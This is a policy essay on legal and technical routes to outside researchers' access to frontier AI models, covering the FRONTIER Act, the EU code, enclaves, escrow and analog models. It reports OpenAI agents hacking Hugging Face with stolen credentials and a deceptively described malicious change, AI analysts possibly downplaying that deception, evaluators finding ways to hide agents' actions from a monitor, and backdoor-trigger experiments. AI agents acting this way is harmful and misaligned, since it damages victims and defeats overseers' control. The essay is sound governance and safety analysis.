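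Independent researchers can take part if the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The Commission then decides which model they examine and why, and the act's confidentiality rules limit what they can publish. Article 92 leaves the practical arrangements, including how the Commission selects its experts, to separate procedural rules. Researchers the Commission has not appointed have no right of access, although they might publish a finding that leads the scientific panel to issue a warning.

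In the United States, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants government to do the testing. He said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced that month with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

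MeriTalk contrasts the bill with President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which sets up voluntary government access for up to 30 days and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under a voluntary scheme, the government, much like an invited evaluator, gets access only if the developer agrees.

Gottheimer's point about clearances is persuasive for tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. It is less persuasive for research on discrimination, or on whether a model deceives ordinary users. That research needs no classified information, and the reviews in his bill would not cover it because they concern serious cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Government testing might also make a release safer without giving other scientists much information about how the model behaves.

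### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, relies mostly on private examiners. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on the biggest companies. Under section 4(c), a large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published safety framework. Under section 5, a very large developer would also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these verifiers.

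| | Annual auditor, section 4(c) | Licensed verifier, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years |
| Choice of examiner | The developer chooses; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The developer chooses from organisations that have shown independence from the AI industry |
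| Access | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The same categories, on request, for assessments and continuing monitoring |
| Reports | Once a year, to the developer | At least every six months, to the government and the developer simultaneously |
| Immunity from suits | None | From most claims over catastrophic harm |

The access clauses cover "systems" but do not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, so what an examiner could demand would depend on her task. An auditor checking whether a company held the safety review it promised needs minutes, test records and interviews, so the developer could plausibly refuse to let her compute gradients. A verifier has a better claim to work on the model itself, because she may have to attack a safeguard to judge whether it is adequate. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to set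 minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, and those requirements could specify which tests need deeper access. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues defined would be an obvious starting point.

Section 5 also covers models that the public never uses, because a verifier would have to assess catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from their release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. These provisions address the strongest argument for a duty, which is that no agreement or exemption guarantees that an outsider will see an internal model.

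Developers could still control how examiners worked. They could forbid an annual auditor to copy or remove files, restrict her note-taking, and make her read everything on their premises. The purpose of these restrictions must be to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but section 4(c) doesn't limit them to what is necessary. An auditor who could not take notes would struggle to compare a year of test results.

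The clause for verifiers, section 5(e), gives developers less room to restrict access. Their restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information." If a restriction materially limits what the verifier can examine, she must describe it in her report. This is a useful safeguard because government officials would know what she had not seen and would be less likely to mistake a limited audit for a thorough one.

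### Penalties and the verifiers' immunity

A developer that refused access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A month's refusal could cost up to $30 million, which is not much to a company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The power to seek an injunction may matter more, because a court could order the company to open its records.

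Only the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could bring these cases. A verifier could refer a violation to them, but the bill does not let her sue for access herself, so in practice her right to enter would depend on officials' willingness to enforce it. The same officials could enforce the annual auditor's right.

Section 5(q) protects verifiers from a different set of lawsuits. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed later caused a catastrophe, people who suffered losses generally could not sue the verifier. The exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier who had met her legal obligations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

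The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Without this immunity, few organisations could afford to assess such risks, because one mistake might make them liable for the whole loss. But the immunity also removes a reason to be careful. The main substitute is the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the organisation verified fail to reach the required level of safety, unless the organisation identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

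Section 5(q) stops accident victims from suing verifiers, but it does not restrain developers, as the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would. For example, it would not protect a verifier against a developer's claim that she had leaked a trade secret. Annual auditors and independent researchers would get no immunity.

### What researchers could learn from the reports

An independent researcher might benefit from reading an audit that someone else conducted. The bill would require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each annual audit and each verifier's main report. She could see from these which safeguards the examiner had tested and which questions remained open.

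The developer would decide what to redact from an annual audit report, and could do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or the mechanisms it uses to prevent risks, or to comply with other laws. It would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. But the drafting is inconsistent, because another clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version of the same report.

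The developer could redact verifiers' reports only as much as was reasonably necessary. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. A researcher who suspected that a redaction hid a failed test could not start such a review. She also could not obtain the full report under the Freedom of Information Act, because section 5 exempts verifiers' reports and their supporting materials from that law.

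Examiners might also learn less from staff than the access clauses suggest. The discussion draft that preceded the bill included whistleblower protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill itself gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee who has to attend an interview with a verifier may still be afraid to volunteer information the verifier didn't ask for.

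The bill leaves two small openings for researchers. A verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, such as a university laboratory. The laboratory would have the same access as the verifier, but it would be bound by the same confidentiality duties and would answer the verifier's questions instead of its own. Any member of the public could also confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public.

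### The bill's prospects and the state laws it would displace

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, the House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September 9. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had pressed for a committee vote on amendments that month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted the bill to require containment of AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

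Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and the bill's main Democratic author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting it. Her office summarized the new version in a November 19 announcement carried by Targeted News Service. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Much of that work happens inside companies, where outsiders see the least. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

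Rep. Trahan's rewrite also affects what states can do. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. It might also block a state law giving university researchers access to frontier models, because a developer could describe that access as a form of third-party auditing. The revised clause would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

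The state measures do little for independent researchers. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to give any evaluator access. The RAISE Act does not give researchers a right to examine a developer's model either.

Two California bills deal with AI auditing. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models. Its original version offered developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims, which would have given them a reason to let the certifiers in. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report their misconduct. A public register could help expose careless auditors, but enrolment would not entitle an auditor to enter a company that had not hired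 her.

### Free access under the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to giving independent researchers access. Companies that voluntarily sign it can rely on it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, contains two commitments to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk.

Appendix 3.5 concerns the evaluations in a developer's own risk assessment. Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The developer appoints these evaluators and uses their results to decide whether its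 model is acceptable, so their position resembles that of the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model reaches the market. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on sale and to the models' chains of thought. They also promise access to the version with the fewest safety measures, if one exists. Evaluators can apply, and the company must publish its criteria for choosing among them. Free access helps researchers who could not pay for the many thousands of queries a careful study may need. The version with the fewest safety measures shows them what a model could do if an attacker got past its safeguards.

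The same measure bars companies from retaliating against these evaluators, through legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing their findings. Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those of a safe harbor and follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The measure thus combines an access duty with an exemption from liability, so evaluators don't have to worry that a company will give them access and then sue them over their reports.

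The code is weak because it relies on the words "adequate" and "independent" and lets companies choose which researchers get access. A company could admit a handful of friendly applicants and call that an adequate number. The promise of free access also covers only models on the market, and companies can drop it for models that count as similar to a safe one. Meta declined to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but it hasn't promised to give researchers access or to refrain from suing them.

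### Who benefits from a duty

Most of these duties would give access to someone other than independent researchers. Article 92 gives it to the Commission and people it appoints, Gottheimer's bill to the NSA, and the FRONTIER Act to organisations that the developer hires. Critics can fairly object that a law of this kind uses the appeal of independent research to create a market for auditors.

An annual auditor under section 4(c) checks whether a developer kept its promises, so she may never look for a danger that the developer's framework omits. A verifier can criticise the framework, but only on catastrophic risk. Neither has a mandate to check whether a model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, raised a similar concern about industry proposals for outside assessment. It also warned that companies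 might capture their assessors and that rules might become "regulatory moats" that protect incumbents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

A verifier can be captured by its clients without being corrupt. If it has only a few very large clients, it can't easily afford to lose one, and section 5 doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more relaxed one when the engagement ends. To get a licence, verifiers must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they still were. These checks would probably catch an obvious conflict of interest, but they would be less likely to catch a verifier that had learned which findings its client disliked.

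Defenders of hired auditors reply that the purpose of access is accountability, which doesn't depend on who chose the question. A verifier with a legal right to records and staff can see what no account holder can. She reports to an official who can order another assessment, and she must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours so that the Secretary of Commerce can consider suspending the model. An academic who discovers the same fault can publish a paper and hope that somebody acts. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, similarly says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." On this view, a duty that serves auditors may do more for the public than one that serves researchers.

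They also argue that wider access weakens security, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights or safety records might leak or steal them. A government can license a small number of organisations, inspect their procedures and punish breaches, but supervising every academic who asked for access would be much harder.

The accountability argument justifies giving auditors access, but it doesn't show that auditors are enough. Auditors check for known risks, which somebody has to discover first. Independent researchers have often done this because they are free to pursue an odd result that no client has asked about. The security argument is a good reason to vet researchers, limit their numbers and make them work on the developer's premises, but not to let the developer choose them. A vetted academic working under those conditions poses roughly the same security risk as a verifier's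 employee.

In 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, proposed taking that choice away from developers through a research access programme with an independent mediator between researchers and companies. A mediator could judge applications on scientific merit and the applicant's ability to keep material safe, so a developer could not quietly turn away its critics. The EU's platform data law already gives public authorities a similar role in vetting researchers who want data from large online platforms. But a mediator can only pass on access that companies agree to provide. To compel access, a legislature would have to attach the programme to an enforceable duty such as the one in section 5(e), add a bar on retaliation like the one in the European code, and decide who pays for the computing power.

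## Ways to give access without handing over the weights

A legislature that created an access duty would have to decide how researchers get access to the model. Sending out copies of the weights is the simplest way, but it is the least popular because of the risk of theft. The mechanisms below keep the large model secured and let researchers work on it or on a substitute.

| Mechanism | Who holds the weights | What the researcher can run | What leaves |
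|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The developer | Prompts and fine-tuning on a fixed version | Text and probabilities |
| Remote experiments | The developer or a hosting service | Code that reads and changes activations | Values she asks to save, after any filtering |
| On-premises review | The developer | Whatever the machines in the room allow | Notes and results that staff have checked |
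| Secure enclave | The developer, which loads a copy into a sealed processor | Code that both sides have approved | Results, to the party both sides chose |
| Escrow | The developer and a custodian | Tests the release conditions permit | Results, or in some schemes the deposit itself |
| Analog model | The developer keeps the large model; anyone can download the small one | Anything, but only on the small model | The small model's weights |

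### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what researchers need from an interface. They classified 66 AI safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Company staff wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied models that their own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18, and only one of those relied on such access. No paper on alignment (making a model behave as its users want) or interpretability (explaining its inner workings) relied on an API alone. The sample probably overstates the companies' share of the field, because it started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those.

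They recommended that developers build a research API with more functions than the commercial ones. It would show the scores the model uses to pick each next word, so a researcher could see how close it came to a dangerous answer. She could also fine-tune the model and compare it with related models that differed only in size or later training. Old versions would stay available after new releases, so another team could repeat her tests. The developer would also tell her which model she was using and how it was trained. One writer who lacked this information explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings, and learned after publishing that the assumption was wrong.

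With such an interface, the researcher sends prompts or a file of training examples. The developer's servers do the computing, store any fine-tuned copy, and return text and scores. The developer can therefore read everything she sends and learn what she suspects. It could then correct the answers she tests without fixing the underlying fault. Detailed outputs also make distillation easier, which means training another model to imitate this one.

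Bucknall and Trager would reserve the most sensitive access for the most trusted researchers, and suggest that a board separate from the company's own research could judge each project. Those researchers might have to keep what they learned confidential, which could prevent them from publishing. A statute could reduce this problem by specifying which features every qualified researcher gets and how long each version must stay available.

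The proposed interface left out weights and activations. Bucknall and Trager considered them too sensitive, and in 2023 few research methods that used them were ready for large models. They also warned that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately work out the weights.

### Experiments on a model's internals from a distance

The researcher who suspects a hidden objective needs those activations. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers might be able to do interpretability work through an API in the future, "but it's not true yet." Within a year, *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described a system that lets them do this with open-weight models.

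The NNsight software lets a researcher write an experiment on a laptop that doesn't have the model. The software records her instructions as a graph, which specifies which values to read inside the model, what to calculate from them and where to write new values back. She sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF merges the graph with the model's own computation, runs it and returns only the values she marked to save.

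In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher sets three of the model's artificial neurons to a high value. The model then writes a word such as "lie" where it would have written "truth". She has changed the model's behaviour without storing any of the model. Several researchers can share one loaded copy, which saves a lot of money. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many processors.

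NDIF doesn't have to hide the weights of models that anyone can download. With a closed model, a researcher could ask the service to save the weights, or enough activations to reconstruct them, so the developer would have to limit what she could take away. Bucknall and Trager note that she could still train a classifier on the activations and see how accurate it was, or switch off part of the model and watch the effect, without seeing the underlying numbers.

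However, researchers often find something by looking at raw data without a particular theory in mind, and a filtered service that returns only summaries makes that harder. Some secrets may also still leak. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that any such service would reveal much of the model's architecture, including the number and size of its components.

### A room on the developer's premises

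Some material is hard to offer through any interface. A researcher who wants to search the training data for documents about the grader, or read what engineers wrote when they first noticed something odd, may have to work on site.

Judges in US software patent cases have long used secure rooms, often ordering a company to put its source code on an offline computer in one. The other side's expert can read the code, take notes and request a limited number of printed pages, but cannot copy the files. For AI research, the developer would also connect the computer to the model. The developer's staff would scan the researcher's test code before she ran it and check her results before she left.

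On-site access can give a researcher the widest view of any mechanism, because she can move between the model, the records and the people who built it. But the developer controls the computer, the hours and the security checks. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion from OpenAI's offices could not query the main model involved. A second team that doubted their findings would need its own invitation from OpenAI to check them on site.

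Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It lists seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work is over. A locked room helps with all three, since a visitor has no remote login that could be stolen and her access ends when she goes home. But travel and lodging cost money, and a study that takes months of trial and error doesn't fit easily into a week's visit.

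### Sealed processors

Researchers also have material to keep private, such as test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data for its next model, which could then score well because it was trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that most proposals for outside access protect only the developer's material. Even the secure arrangements that Casper and colleagues proposed would keep the work on the developer's servers, where the developer could watch it.

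A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the researcher. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side compares this fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to, and sends its material only if the two match.

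OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of sensitive material, they used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. The computation took little more than a minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Confidentiality was incomplete, since the institute could see the model's whole architecture. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its data, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

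In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial using real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

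*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) sets out the procedure. One side rents the enclave, which lets that side switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Both sides check the fingerprint. They can first exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real material over encrypted connections. Either side may hide parts of its code, and a program checks that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it, releases the results to whichever side they chose, and shuts down.

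The trial did not fully meet this design. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the engineers could not replace within the project, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to check all the code. Google's own services verified the fingerprint. An enclave protects its user only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against that user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing to some extent. Most of the account's writers work for Google or OpenMined. The account describes the method but does not give Gemini's scores.

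The fingerprint identifies the software but does not by itself prove that the developer loaded the same weights its customers use, so a developer could submit a better-behaved version. Larger models also need clusters of processors, and the timing of traffic between processors might reveal how the model works.

The approval step may be the biggest obstacle for independent researchers. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does. An evaluator with a fixed set of questions needs approval only once, but a researcher who changes her experiment after every result needs it for each change, and the developer can refuse any of these requests. A duty to provide access through enclaves would have to limit the grounds for refusal.

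### Ordinary software escrow

In an enclave, the developer still has to supply its model for each test. Under escrow, a third party would already have a copy.

Businesses have used software escrow for decades. A hospital that buys a records system usually gets a program it can run, but not the source code needed to repair it. If the seller goes bankrupt, the hospital may be stuck with faults that nobody can fix. To guard against that, the seller deposits the source code with an escrow agent and adds later versions as it releases them. The agent checks that the files are complete and, for a higher fee, that they produce a working program.

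The contract lists the events that release the code, usually the seller's bankruptcy, the closure of its business or its failure to provide promised support. When the hospital claims that one has occurred, the agent notifies the seller, which has a short time to object. If the seller objects, the dispute usually goes to arbitration or a court, and the agent keeps the code until someone decides. If the hospital wins, it may use the code only to maintain its own system.

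These conditions would do little for AI safety research, because a researcher isn't a party to the contract and a prosperous developer would never trigger a release. But software escrow shows that companies will deposit valuable secrets with a third party when a customer insists and the conditions are narrow.

### Biological deposits under the Budapest Treaty

Patent law uses deposits for a purpose closer to research. An inventor must describe an invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it. A strain of bacteria found in soil may be impossible to recreate from a description, so patent offices accept a deposit of the living strain. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a deposit at one approved collection counts in every member state.

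The collection tests whether the sample is alive and stores it for at least 30 years. If it dies, the applicant can replace it. The treaty requires collections to supply samples to people who are legally entitled to them, but patent law determines who is entitled. In the United States, the applicant must lift almost all restrictions once the patent is granted. Under European rules, an applicant can insist that only an independent expert receives the sample before the grant. People who obtain a sample must promise to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on while the patent or application is in force.

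Weights resemble these bacteria because a written description can't replace them. The independent expert also resembles a vetted researcher, since both may study the material but not share it freely. But a patent applicant can safely release samples because the patent will stop competitors from selling the invention. A developer has no comparable monopoly over its weights and relies mainly on keeping them secret. A custodian that sent copies to every qualified laboratory would soon end that secrecy. It would do better to keep the weights and run researchers' experiments on its own machines.

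### What escrow of weights would need

Few people have proposed escrow for model weights. It comes up in discussions of how to keep developers from deleting retired models, but there seems to be no detailed public scheme for giving researchers access to deposited weights.

The custodian would need excellent security and no stake in the outcome. Large cloud companies have the security and the hardware, but several of them build rival models or invest in companies that do. A government laboratory would avoid that conflict, but it would give one state a copy of every important model, which developers and other governments might reasonably dislike.

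Storing the weights would be easy, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single drive. Running the model takes a rack of expensive processors and the developer's own software, which would have to be part of the deposit and may work only on particular chips. A developer could also deposit the wrong file, by mistake or on purpose, so the custodian should send identical prompts to its copy and to the public service and compare the answers, much as an escrow agent checks that source code produces a working program.

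Under a cheaper alternative, the developer would keep the only copy of the weights, register a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and periodically publish a proof that it still had the matching file. This would discourage deletion without creating another copy that could be stolen, but it would give researchers no access.

For research, the custodian might reasonably release the deposit after a serious incident, when the model is retired, or when the developer refuses an application that an independent body has approved. "Release" could mean opening the deposit at the custodian's site for a particular experiment. The rules would need a deadline for resolving objections, because under ordinary escrow a dispute can freeze the deposit, and a developer with good lawyers might keep it frozen until the model was obsolete.

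Developers revise their models often, so a single deposit would soon stop matching what the public uses. This is less of a problem for bacteria, which culture collections try to keep unchanged. The law would have to specify which changes required a new deposit, and whether developers must also deposit the version from before safety training.

Liability for a leak may be the hardest question. Software escrow agents commonly cap the damages they will pay, and hardly anyone would agree to hold a leading model's weights without a cap. But the cap would be tiny compared with the model's value, so the developer would bear most of the loss from a leak it could not have prevented. A government could cover the difference, though taxpayers would then carry the risk.

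Escrow makes the most sense for models that a developer has withdrawn. A leak would usually do less commercial damage by then, and researchers who want to repeat an old study might have no other way to run the model.

### Small substitutes for large models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian, would let laboratories keep the weights of their frontier models private but require them to publish the weights of smaller "analog" models. A laboratory would have one to three months after releasing a frontier model to publish an analog with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. It would train the analog on the same data and for the same objectives, then distil the large model into it. Anyone could download the analog, read its activations and fine-tune it without applying to the laboratory, but they would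 get only a general description of the training data.

The proposal puts the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This estimate looks far too low. It assumes 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training, whereas Meta reported about 1.46 million for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of the same size. A laboratory that used all of its frontier training data would probably come closer to Meta's figure. The largest developers could still afford the mandate, but its cost would not be negligible.

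The scientific case depends on whether discoveries on a small model carry over to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment, led by one of their co-authors, on models with a planted back door that made them misbehave when their input contained a trigger. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the experimenters almost eliminated the fault with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They then translated the vector for 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models with the same fault, and the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5% of the time. In another study, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked about as well on an 8-billion-parameter version as vectors made for it.

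These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was about eightfold, whereas an 8-billion-parameter analog would stand in for a model 20 to 200 times larger. The second study found that models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters arrange their representations of words in similar ways. This makes larger jumps plausible, but the study did not test them.

Both experiments also started with a known behaviour and tested whether a remedy would transfer. An independent researcher often wants to know whether the large model has a fault at all, and finding no fault in an analog can't settle that. The large model may be able to recognise a test or conceal an aim even if the analog cannot. Researchers who spoke to Bucknall and Trager had met a simpler version of this problem. One said that the best models easily kept track of what x and y stood for in a conversation, while a large open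 model struggled, so studying the smaller open model might reveal little about how the ability worked. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours unique to the largest models might not appear in analogs, and call the research on transfer "nascent".

The mandate would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, because it applies after release. An outsider could not translate a steering vector between the two models alone, because that requires comparing the internals of both, and only the developer has those of the large one. A researcher who found a hidden objective in the analog would have strong grounds for asking the developer to look for it in the original, but she would need one of the other kinds of access to check the answer.

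## The case for access by agreement with the developer

Most outsiders who have examined the internals of a closed frontier model did so by agreement with its developer. The agreement is usually a contract that sets out what they may examine, for how long, and what they may publish afterwards.

Supporters of access by agreement can point first to its speed. OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face by July 13, 2026, and outside investigators started work in OpenAI's offices on July 29. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, has not yet become law.

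Two parties can also change a contract more easily than a legislature can change a statute. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a draft critique by its staff and interviews with key employees. By March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A law written in 2023 would probably have required tests of finished models but not these later kinds of work.

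Agreements have also given outside researchers access to models that the public has never used. Each developer that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI, though no US statute entitled METR to either.

A developer that chooses which researchers get access can check their security as well as their skills. This precaution is reasonable because attackers target evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its keys to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

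Finally, a company that invites an investigator has less reason to obstruct her than one that is ordered to admit her. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body with a voluntary agreement with the company, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

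### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of access by invitation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to do it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they planned to spend two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back for two more after they questioned how it had put the data together. When their second private report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

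The investigators ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To read all the transcripts on site, each investigator would have had to read about 70 extremely long transcripts a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

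Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the web forum LessWrong pointed to an example of the problems that relying on AI to analyse transcripts can cause. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocent-sounding description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, which the investigators used to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators had no specific evidence that either AI had played it down on purpose, but most of their analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

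The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it after the attack. The company said its own researchers could not use it either. The seven agreed questions did not cover earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, or OpenAI's response.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to appear word for word in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

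One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. Because the board can demand evidence, its investigators don't have to consider whether an airline will let them investigate its next crash.

A second exercise at OpenAI, from July 21 to August 11, went deeper technically, but the public learned less from it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, working under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the faults in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had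 not verified the fixes. The public received a broad summary, and the agreement barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted.

### The September pledges

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer under an agreement with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

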